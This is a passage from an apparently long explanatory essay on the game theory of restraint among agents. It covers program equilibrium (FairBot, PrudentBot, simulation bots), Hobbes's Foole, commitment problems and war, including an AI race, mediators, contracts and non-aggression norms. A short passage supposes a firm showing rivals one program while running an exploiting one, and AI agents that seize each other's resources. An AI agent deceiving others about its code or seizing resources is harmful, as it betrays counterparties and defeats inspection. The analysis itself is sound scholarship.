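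A separate difficulty is that Gauthier's constrained maximisers keep to the terms rational bargainers would have agreed on, even when no bargaining took place. Saying that an agent should honour a deal it would have made in circumstances it was never in is different from saying that it should honour one it made and profits from. People who imagine the bargain differently can arrive at different duties, and Gauthier's own version may exclude those with nothing to offer.

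### Programs that can read each other

A computer program avoids part of the problem because it runs as written when the time comes to act. Its author sets its disposition in the code, where others can read it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a game around this, starting from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's text, and both then choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

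Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Unlike grim trigger, it punishes a breach in the same round, so it works even when the players meet only once.

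The method extends to any number of players and to any game with a finite number of actions. The shared program has a part for each player, and if any one player submits something else, the other parts hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can generate, provided each player gets at least this minimum. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, some of these outcomes are lopsided. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With our payoffs, they average 1.8 and 3.8 respectively. The first player accepts this because the other's program will defect against any program written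 to get more.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares text rather than behavior. Two copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one states the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate". If the two firms in our example hired different programmers, both could sincerely adopt the rule "cooperate with anyone who follows this rule", and their agents would still rob each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

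Cruder ways of reading code have done no better. In a tournament that Filan entered, many programs searched their opponent's text for a passage that would mean "I will cooperate" on its own, even though the rest of the program could override it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), which replaces code with prose strategies that a language model interprets, describes an earlier open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

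### Cooperation by proof

A better program would base its move on what its opponent does. But if two programs each run the other to copy its move, neither finishes, because each run starts another. Barasz and colleagues avoid this loop with a program called FairBot, using a result that Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return, so no program can exploit it.

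Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much less obvious. Each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, without giving them a hint, and all of them got it wrong at first.

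The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove □X → X, where □X means "the system can prove X", then it can prove X itself. The system can therefore prove □X → X only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though □X → X says only that a proof of X would be correct.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has five steps.

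1. The second FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the first does, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. Both statements follow directly from the code, so the system can prove them.
2. Together they give: if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. If the system can prove the combined statement "A and B", it can prove each half separately.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
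5. This has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the system can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument uses only what the programs do, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages, or even if they search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. The outcome also depends on what they try to prove. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, the logic would be the same if the labels "cooperate" and "defect" were swapped. Two programs that defected if they found a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, would both find the proof and defect. FairBot's search thus works like a self-fulfilling prophecy, so its author has to make it look for a proof of cooperation.

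No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch gave each FairBot a limit of k characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. If k is too small for any proof to fit, both programs defect. Both programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

### Looking at how a program treats others

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 3 points from this, but would have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard the difference as a waste and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot and another PrudentBot would each pass both.

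The second test needs slightly stronger assumptions than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Arithmetic alone cannot prove that FairBot will defect, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in a system that adds the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. If it used arithmetic alone for both searches, it could not cooperate even with its own copy.

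Barasz and colleagues also proved that some test of this kind is unavoidable. Their proof covers programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If such a program considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. It cannot distinguish the two because both provably cooperate with it, and they differ only in how they treat others. PrudentBot therefore follows a second-order norm, a rule about how to treat a party given how that party treats others. This does not settle whether it is right to exploit an unconditional cooperator, as PrudentBot does. Peter Danielson argued, against Gauthier, that rational agents should do so.

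No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it always defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two of these proof-based programs ever behave differently toward another such program, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Axelrod found the same difficulty in repeated games, where the best rule also depends on who else is playing. Barasz and colleagues think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, which is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

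### Cooperation by simulation

Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do, though proofs about a short program may be manageable. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) returns to the simpler idea of running the opponent's program, but removes the endless loop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

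When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. At each step, the chain stops with probability ε. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one below, so both players cooperate with certainty. Each needs (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, since both begin by cooperating and then copy a move of the opponent's. The comparison holds for the numbers too. Suppose the other player submits a program that defects with probability d. Oesterheld's program then defects only if it runs a simulation and sees a defection, which has probability (1 − ε)d. It runs this simulation separately from the real move, so the two results are independent. With our payoffs, the other player expects

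3 + [2 − 3(1 − ε)]d − (1 − ε)d².

The bracket compares what a slight tendency to defect gains with what it costs. Each unit of d gains T − R = 2 points by exploiting a cooperator and loses R − S = 3 points, with probability 1 − ε, by provoking a defection. If the bracket is zero or negative, no value of d gives more than 3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3,

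so ε can be at most 1/3. Tit for tat requires δ to be at least the same 2/3. The chance 1 − ε that the program looks one step further back takes the place of the chance δ that another round follows.

A player who always defects has an expected score of 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 as long as ε is no more than 1/2. When ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, constant defection scores less than 3, but occasional defection can score more. At ε = 0.4, constant defection averages 2.6 points, and defecting one time in six averages about 3.02. The same limits, 1/3 and 1/2, applied to the forgiveness of generous tit for tat, because ε and forgiveness are both the probability of cooperating with a partner who has defected.

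*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses T = 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit on ε to 2/3 because a smaller temptation leaves room for more unconditional cooperation. In practice a low ε is safer. With T = 5, a constant defector gains 4ε points from the program, and the program loses ε. However, a lower ε also makes the chain of simulations longer.

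### Whether different programs can cooperate

Two parties that are equally committed to conditional restraint may still have programmed it differently. Oesterheld asked whether FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program would cooperate with each other, and found that they mostly do. For example, the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it provably cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. Together, these two facts meet the condition of Löb's theorem, which implies that both cooperate. None of these programs can cooperate with Tennenholtz's original one, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

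PrudentBot looks for proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the simulating program cooperates even with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore let PrudentBot accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is no more than 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05, PrudentBot defects because the simulating program is too likely to cooperate with DefectBot, and the simulating program then defects 95% of the time. Both programmers meant to cooperate with conditional cooperators, and both could read the other's code perfectly, but they get almost nothing from each other because they disagreed about how strict a conditional cooperator has to be.

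This problem becomes worse outside the prisoner's dilemma, where it may be unclear which move counts as cooperating. Barasz and colleagues say that their programs offer no guidance in games with several good outcomes, since they only turn one bargaining problem into another. If the two agents in Stastny and colleagues' matching game exchange code, each learns what the other regards as fair, which it would otherwise have learned only through a failed deal, but it must still decide whether to accept the other's view. Similarly, an agent that reads the other's code can see that the other will borrow idle computing time overnight, but cannot determine from the code whether the borrowing is a breach.

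### More than two parties

Simulation has another problem when there are three players. Oesterheld's program would have to run two others, each of which would have to run two more. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. This is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves the problem by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

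The position of the first number below ε determines how many earlier rounds a program simulates. If the first number on the list is below ε, there are no earlier rounds, and the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the list with one or more numbers removed from the start. Each run simulates an earlier round, so the process has to end. The program then responds to the whole simulated history, so it can follow rules such as grim trigger. Oesterheld's original program could not, because it responded to only one simulated move.

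Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs can't reuse results, their expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though they are certain to finish. If they store each result and look it up when needed, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε. Cooper and colleagues proved that, with this arrangement, simulation can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

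Without a shared source of randomness, simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate can also defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, and up to two defectors get 14 each while everyone else gets nothing. A third option is to hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third one does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

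Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects three times out of four and uses its random numbers so that all the simulated rounds in any one run show the same choice. Each of the other two runs its own simulation with its own random numbers, so each independently sees a defection with probability 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time. The rest of the time, the first pirate gets 14 if it actually defected and 10 if it did not. Its overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, it averages about 10.66. Neither response deters it, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. With shared random numbers, both pirates would see the same simulated history and could hire their lawyers together.

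The difficulty arises because the punishment needs two parties to act at once. Cooper and colleagues showed that separate random numbers are enough for any number of players in games where each player's action changes everybody's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can also manage without shared numbers, as Oesterheld's first program shows. But collective sanctions against an aggressor often work only if several states impose them together. In arrangements of that kind, each member must be able to read the offender correctly and must also know what the others have read.

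### Partial transparency

So far, each program has been able to read the other's complete code. Real parties usually see much less, and they often have reasons to keep their code private. Companies that trade shares by computer keep their programs secret because a competitor who could read them would profit at their expense. A charity, however, might well publish its program for deciding grants, since other donors could then commit to matching them.

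*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how little agents can know about each other and still cooperate. Each agent observes only a single number that measures how different the two are, and can follow a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is below a certain level". An agent that changed its rule to exploit the other would raise the difference and so lose the other's cooperation. The researchers proved that this one number can make the same cooperative outcomes possible as full transparency. They also trained simple learning systems that reached cooperation in this way.

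A simplified case shows how accurate the measure has to be. Suppose both agents see the same verdict, "alike" or "different", and cooperate only if it is "alike". When both follow this rule, the verdict is "alike" with probability h, and each expects 3h + (1 − h), or 1 + 2h. An agent that switches to constant defection still gets the verdict "alike" with probability f, and expects 5f + (1 − f), or 1 + 4f. An agent gains nothing by switching if h is at least twice f. Gauthier's condition approaches the same ratio of 2 when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser. The measure must also detect the relevant differences, since two language models trained on the same data may resemble each other in almost every way and still have different instructions about whether to keep agreements.

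In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) keep full access but vary how strongly each agent responds to what it reads. Two agents each choose a number between −5 and 5. An agent's probability of cooperating rises with its own number plus γ times the other's, where γ is the strength of the response. At γ = 0, the agents ignore each other's numbers. Each agent then adjusts its number step by step in whatever direction raises its own payoff.

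Suppose both agents currently cooperate half the time. If one raises its number slightly, it becomes more likely to cooperate, and this costs it the average of T − R and P − S, or 1.5 points per unit of probability. The other agent becomes more likely to cooperate too, by γ times as much, and each unit of this is worth the average of R − S and T − P, or 3.5 points. Cooperation therefore starts to rise if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, which means that γ must be above

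(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S) = 3/7.

In simulations by Todorov and colleagues, purely selfish agents switched from learning to defect to learning to cooperate at almost exactly this point.

Agents can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium, however. At γ = 0.7, both agents' numbers rose toward 5, where they cooperate almost all the time. Yet an agent could have gained about 1 point by lowering its number a long way in a single jump, because the other's response was too weak to cancel the gain. The agents never discovered this because they changed their numbers only in small steps, and each small step down would have lost them points. At γ = 1.5, even the large jump would not have gained an agent any points. A population that looks cooperative during training may therefore be vulnerable to a newcomer that has learned differently.

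Todorov and colleagues also let the agents learn how strongly to respond to each other. Agents that began with γ at 1.5 kept cooperating, while agents that began with no response did not reliably discover that responding would help them. Being able to read another agent's disposition does not help an agent that has not learned to act on it. Language models may have less trouble with this, because they can already write programs that read and respond to an opponent's code (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*).

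This assumes that the program an agent shows is the program that will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up. A firm that wanted to exploit its rivals could show them FairBot and run DefectBot, and its rivals would then have correct proofs about the wrong program. In a repeated relationship the victims would find out and stop cooperating, but readable dispositions were attractive mainly because they would make repetition unnecessary. For a single encounter, somebody has to be able to inspect the program that is really running and stop its owner from replacing it afterward.

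## The view that restraint needs enforcement

Sceptics about voluntary restraint think every lasting agreement needs an enforcer, and that neither a good record nor a disposition that others can read is a substitute. Someone who can inspect a running program and stop its owner from replacing it is already a kind of enforcer.

The penalty need not be large. Suppose an enforcer fines an agent F points whenever it seizes. Seizing then earns 5 − F against a partner that holds back, where restraint earns 3, and 1 − F against a partner that seizes, where restraint earns 0. Any fine above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice in both cases. If the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be above 4.

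### Hobbes and the Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this view its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). His argument assumes that some people, not necessarily most, enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest limits, but they would not survive long if they only defended themselves. Without a common power to keep everyone in check, striking first is therefore the most reasonable way to be safe, even for people who want nothing from their neighbours.

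Hobbes still thought that people can see by reason that they should seek peace, and he called the rules for doing so laws of nature. These laws always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act peacefully only when they have some security that others will do the same. Someone who gives up the right to attack while others keep it becomes their prey. Exchanging promises does not change this, because whoever keeps their side first "does but betray himself to his enemy".

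In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes considers an objection from a character called the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them. He asks why breaking an agreement should be against reason when it benefits the breaker, especially if the gain is so great that the breaker no longer has to fear anyone, as when a man seizes a kingdom.

Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already kept its side or some power can compel performance, because he thinks other mutual promises do not bind. He first says we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a lucky result does not make a reckless breach wise. He then argues that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A person who thinks it reasonable to cheat allies can keep them only as long as they don't notice this, and it is foolish to stake one's life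 on other people's mistakes. A rebel who wins a throne also teaches others to take it the same way.

This reply works best when exposure is likely. Suppose an agent belongs to a group whose members deal with each other at δ = 0.9, and it can steal without the victim knowing who did it. The theft brings 2 extra points. Exposure would cut the agent's payoff from 3 to 1 in every later round, a loss of 18 points on average. The theft therefore pays if the chance of exposure is below one in nine. The Foole's example of seizing a kingdom is harder still to answer, because a successful usurper may need no allies. Hobbes can only reply that success is too unlikely to count on, which will sometimes be false.

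Hobbes rejected the view, held by some writers, that a person may break faith with heretics or known promise-breakers. He argued that if someone's faults are a good enough reason to break an agreement with them, those faults were already a good enough reason not to make it.

### A known last round

The Foole's question is especially hard to answer when a relationship is about to end. Suppose our two agents know that their firms will shut them down after 100 rounds. As in the hundred-round game in the first section, both will seize in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. In round 99, each agent expects 1 point from round 100 whatever it does now. With that point included, seizing brings 6 instead of 4 if the other agent shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the other seizes. Each earlier round adds another point to every payoff, which leaves the comparison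 unchanged. Both agents therefore seize in every round, and each ends with 100 points instead of the 300 it would have earned under mutual restraint.

Restraint can unravel even if the agents know only the latest possible end, not the exact one. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of leading to another, but the agents' contracts rule out a round 1,001. They have less than one chance in 20,000 of reaching round 1,000, but if they did, both would seize. Both would therefore seize in round 999 too, and so on back to the first round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats players' uncertainty about when a repeated game will end as crucial.

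However, this argument requires the players to be very sure of each other. To seize in round 99, an agent must be sure that the other will seize in round 100 whatever happens. To seize in round 98, it must also be sure that the other is sure of this, and seizing in round 1 requires nearly a hundred such layers of certainty. An agent that doubts any of them may do better by cooperating for a while. Unravelling therefore explains why restraint fails near a known end better than it explains why restraint would fail at the beginning.

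### A promise from a party that is growing stronger

Restraint can also fail when the future is long, if one side expects to become much stronger. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, there should be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. The absence of a world government does not by itself explain why states fail to agree on such a division. Part of his explanation is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit itself to keeping the current division once it is stronger.

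An example based on a model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how this happens. Two parties divide 10 points each round and value each round's points at 0.9 times the previous round's, so all the rounds together are worth 100 points at the start. Either party can start a fight at any time. The winner takes all the points from then on, but the fight permanently reduces them from 10 to 8 per round. The rising party would win with probability 0.3 now and 0.7 from the next round onward.

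If the parties fight now, the declining party expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 points and the rising party 24. Both would do better if they split every round 6 to 4 in the declining party's favour. But from the second round, the rising party could expect 56 points from a fight, equivalent to 5.6 points in every round, so it would no longer accept 4. The declining party can get at most all 10 points now and 4.4 in each later round, or 10 + 0.9 × 44 = 49.6 in total. This is less than the 56 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

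| | Declining party | Rising party |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 56 | 24 |
| Split every round 6 to 4 | 60 | 40 |
| The most the rising party can credibly offer | 49.6 | 50.4 |

Let Δ be the increase in the rising party's chance of winning and d the share that fighting destroys. Powell shows that if both parties care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining party attacks when

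Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining party loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what it loses by fighting at all. With d = 0.2, an increase of more than 0.25 in the rising party's chance of winning is enough to make the declining party attack. A slower change can prevent the attack. If the rising party's chance grew from 0.3 to 0.7 in four equal steps, one per round, that party could let the declining party have all 10 points in each of the first four rounds. The declining party would then expect about 63 points from peace and would not attack.

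Neither side in this example is mistaken about the other's power or motives, so better information would not help. As Fearon points out, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. It also has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain no bargaining power from its growth, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now.

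A large advantage from striking first can cause the same problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer peace to a gunfight. Tit for tat cannot help them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot first is dead and cannot retaliate. Suppose whichever of two states attacks first wins 70% of the time, and each loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Each then expects a net 60% of the prize from attacking first, so any peaceful division would leave at least one of them with less than it expects from attacking.

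Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large, and says that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks wars against rising powers are more common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of an attack before one of them succeeds. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the shift in power would be large and fast, which is the dangerous combination in Powell's model.

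### Mediators

The ability to make binding promises is not enough to secure restraint, because if only one agent bound itself to hold back, the other would still gain by seizing. Tewolde and colleagues list other devices that fail, including free discussion before the game and a third party that only recommends moves. Seizing remains the dominant choice in each case.

A mediator goes further and acts for the parties. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe one for the prisoner's dilemma, following earlier work by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player may play for itself or delegate its move. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects on its behalf. With our payoffs, the game becomes:

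| | Second holds back | Second seizes | Second delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| First seizes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The first agent gets as much by delegating as by seizing if the second plays for itself, and 3 instead of 1 if the second also delegates. Delegating is never worse than either alternative, so an agent can delegate without knowing anything about the other. If the other rejects the agreement, the delegating agent gets 1 instead of the 0 that a trusting cooperator would get. Both agents seizing is still an equilibrium, though, because neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

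Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the largest total payoff while giving no single player a reason to withdraw. But when Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because their interests differed from the mediator's or because they wanted to exploit those who had delegated. The researchers therefore had to add a constraint that gave each agent an incentive to take part. In games with many rounds, the mediator could also achieve more when agents had to commit for several rounds at a time.

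### Contracts

Under a contract, the agents choose their own moves but agree to change how many points those moves earn. Suppose both agree that if only one of them seizes, it must transfer 2.5 points to the other. The lone defector then keeps 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2.5 = 2.5.

| | Second holds back | Second seizes |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| First seizes | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

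An agent that holds back gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 2.5 instead of 1 if the other seizes. Holding back is therefore strictly dominant once the contract is in force, and mutual seizure is no longer an equilibrium. Any payment above 2 would have this effect. Unlike a fine that goes to the enforcer, the payment also compensates the victim.

Both parties have to accept the contract before they play, and if either rejects it, both are back in the original game. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players cannot reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only promise payments on its own. When Tewolde and colleagues tested several such arrangements on language models, contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation.

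### When one side will not agree

A mediator needs both parties' trust and real control over their moves. An agent that delegates its accounts but keeps a second way into its rival's computers has given up very little. A contract needs someone who can establish a breach and collect the payment, and a loss that payment can make good. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object that may be worth far less to anyone else than to an owner who is attached to it. A state that has lost its independence, or a person who has died, can't collect the payment.

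Both remedies also need consent. The two agents seem to have a reason to give it, since agreeing brings each of them 3 points and refusing brings 1. But a party has no reason to sign if it is strong enough to get more than 3 by force, or if it expects the other to hold back anyway, since it can then get 5 without a contract and only 3 with one. The sceptic can therefore object to unconditional cooperation on the grounds that it removes the other side's reason to accept enforcement.

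Hobbes's sovereign can restrain someone who rejects the norm, because it does not need each person's consent to every rule. It can also protect those too weak to retaliate, since a fine above 2 deters an attacker however helpless the victim is. It can settle honest disagreements too. Hobbes argued that nobody is a fit judge in their own case, and that parties who dispute what happened, or whether it broke the law, remain at war unless they submit to an arbitrator. An enforcer could decide whether borrowing idle computing time overnight counts as theft, a question neither agent can settle for the other.

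### What can partly replace an enforcer

In repeated play, each side can carry out its own threats, so no third party is needed. Hobbes himself observed that kings live without a common power over them, with forts and spies along their borders, and that their subjects still work and prosper. The sceptic's argument is strongest where one blow can end the relationship or where power shifts quickly, because the threat of later retaliation then has little force.

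When a relationship has a known end, a little enforcement can support a lot of restraint. Suppose that before their 100 rounds begin, each agent deposits 2.5 points with a third party, which keeps the deposit of whoever seizes first and returns the others at the end. Seizing in round 100 now gains 2 points and loses 2.5, so an agent that has not seized before holds back. Because both agents can expect restraint in the last round, the threat of mutual seizure deters seizing in all the earlier ones. A deposit smaller than a single round's reward protects 300 points for each agent.

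Parties can need even less enforcement when each can see how the other is disposed to act. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes a divorcing couple who may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If each side can see whom the other has hired, choosing a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and the payoffs match those of delegating to a mediator. The couple can therefore use separate lawyers instead of a shared mediator, provided the lawyers reliably act according to type. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself, works in much the same way.

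Kalai and colleagues proved that voluntary commitments of this kind can support any outcome of a two-player game that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The commitments must be compatible, though. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its final move.

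With these arrangements, the enforcer doesn't have to punish every breach, only make sure that a lawyer, program or deposit works as intended. The sceptic can fairly ask who will do that between hostile states. But the sceptic's own solution, a power that can force both agents to comply, raises a similar question, because that power can also take what they hold and nobody stands above it to impose a fine. Its restraint has to rest on its need for their continued cooperation, or on a rule it keeps without being forced to.

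## Refraining from aggression toward everyone

A ruler that nobody can punish may leave its subjects' property alone because it needs their work. If machines could do that work more cheaply, the ruler would lose that reason for restraint. Defenders of the fourth position want restraint to continue even after such changes. They hold that no party should attack or rob any other, including those that reject the rule and those that could never reciprocate.

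Refraining from aggression requires much less than unconditional cooperation. A party that follows this rule may still refuse to trade with a rival, withhold help from it, warn others about it and defend itself. Pacifists give up defence too. Suppose one of our two agents reads the other's code and learns that it will seize whatever it can. A constrained maximiser, which holds back only toward other constrained maximisers, would seize first. An agent that refrains from aggression toward everyone would secure its accounts, end any joint business and use force only if the other tried to break in.

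### Misjudged strangers

An agent that attacks everyone who does not share its norm has to judge whether each stranger shares it, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that each such agent mistakes a stranger who shares the norm for one who does not 5% of the time. When two of these agents meet, they avoid a fight only if both judge correctly, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. They fight in the other 9.75% of meetings, although both accept the same norm. If they judge each other afresh every time, the chance of at least one fight in ten meetings is 1 − 0.9025¹⁰, or about 64%.

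When attackers are rare, many of the strangers an agent strikes preemptively will be harmless. If 50 strangers in 1,000 would attack, and the agent strikes everyone it judges to be an attacker but misjudges 5% of each group, it will strike an average of 47.5 attackers and 47.5 of the 950 harmless strangers. Half of its victims are then harmless. If only 10 in 1,000 would attack, about five out of six victims are harmless, and if half would attack, only one in 20 is. This argument for the floor is therefore strong when most strangers are peaceful, but becomes weak as attackers become the majority.

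Such mistakes can also frighten peaceful parties into striking first. Suppose an agent prefers peace even to a successful attack, valuing peace at 3 points, striking a peaceful party at 2.8, mutual attack at 1, and being struck while holding back at 0. If p is the chance that a stranger will strike, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and striking is worth 2.8(1 − p) + p, so striking is better once p is above 1/6.

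Suppose one stranger in ten is set on attacking, and the rest strike only those they judge hostile. If they misjudge 5% of the time, p is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and holding back is still better. If they misjudge 10% of the time, p rises to 19%, and an agent that knows nothing about the stranger it meets should strike. Since everyone can work this out, all may end up striking. If the peaceful nine-tenths had kept the floor, and everyone had known it, p would have stayed at 10%.

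Defence makes it easier to refrain from aggression. If better locks raised the payoff of being struck from 0 to 0.5, holding back would remain the better choice until p passed 2/7, or about 29%. But these numbers apply to agents that attack only out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents are also tempted to attack out of greed, and reassurance doesn't remove that temptation.

### Third parties who watch

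A greedy agent may still hold back if others are watching. With our usual payoffs, robbing someone who cannot retaliate brings 2 extra points. Suppose one of the robber's trading partners would leave for good if it learned of the robbery, cutting the robber's payoff from that relationship from 3 to 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, the robber then loses 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 points, so the robbery is a net loss on average once the chance that the partner learns of it is above 2/9. This deterrent can protect even a weak victim, but only if the partner cares what happened to the victim, and people have often watched the mistreatment of outsiders or animals without caring.

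Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, applies this reasoning to observers nobody has met. Critch (2026) argues in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that a party that follows simple, widely acceptable norms has more potential partners and devotes fewer resources to permanent hostility. Such a party also gives other civilizations that might observe it less reason to treat it as a threat. Critch thinks it reasonably likely that Earth is inside a simulation or an artificial habitat whose makers are watching. Few people will restrain themselves for that reason, but his main argument does not depend on it.

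### Norms that work at every scale

That argument starts from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't arrange a time or place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. The most obvious option is the right one because each expects the other to pick it. Such an option is now called a Schelling point.

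Critch looks for Schelling points among moral judgements. He asks what answer a population would most often give to a question such as "Is stealing good or bad?" if everyone were trying to give the most common answer and knew that everyone else was too. He considers all plausible intelligent civilizations, the widest population he can think of. They share no history or culture, so they can rely only on what any successful civilization would know. "Bad" here means only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal, so exceptions are possible.

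His definition of stealing has to make sense to all of them. He proposes that stealing is "violating the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem capable of mutual coordination" without its permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He excludes predation and parasitism that are stable enough for everyone to expect.

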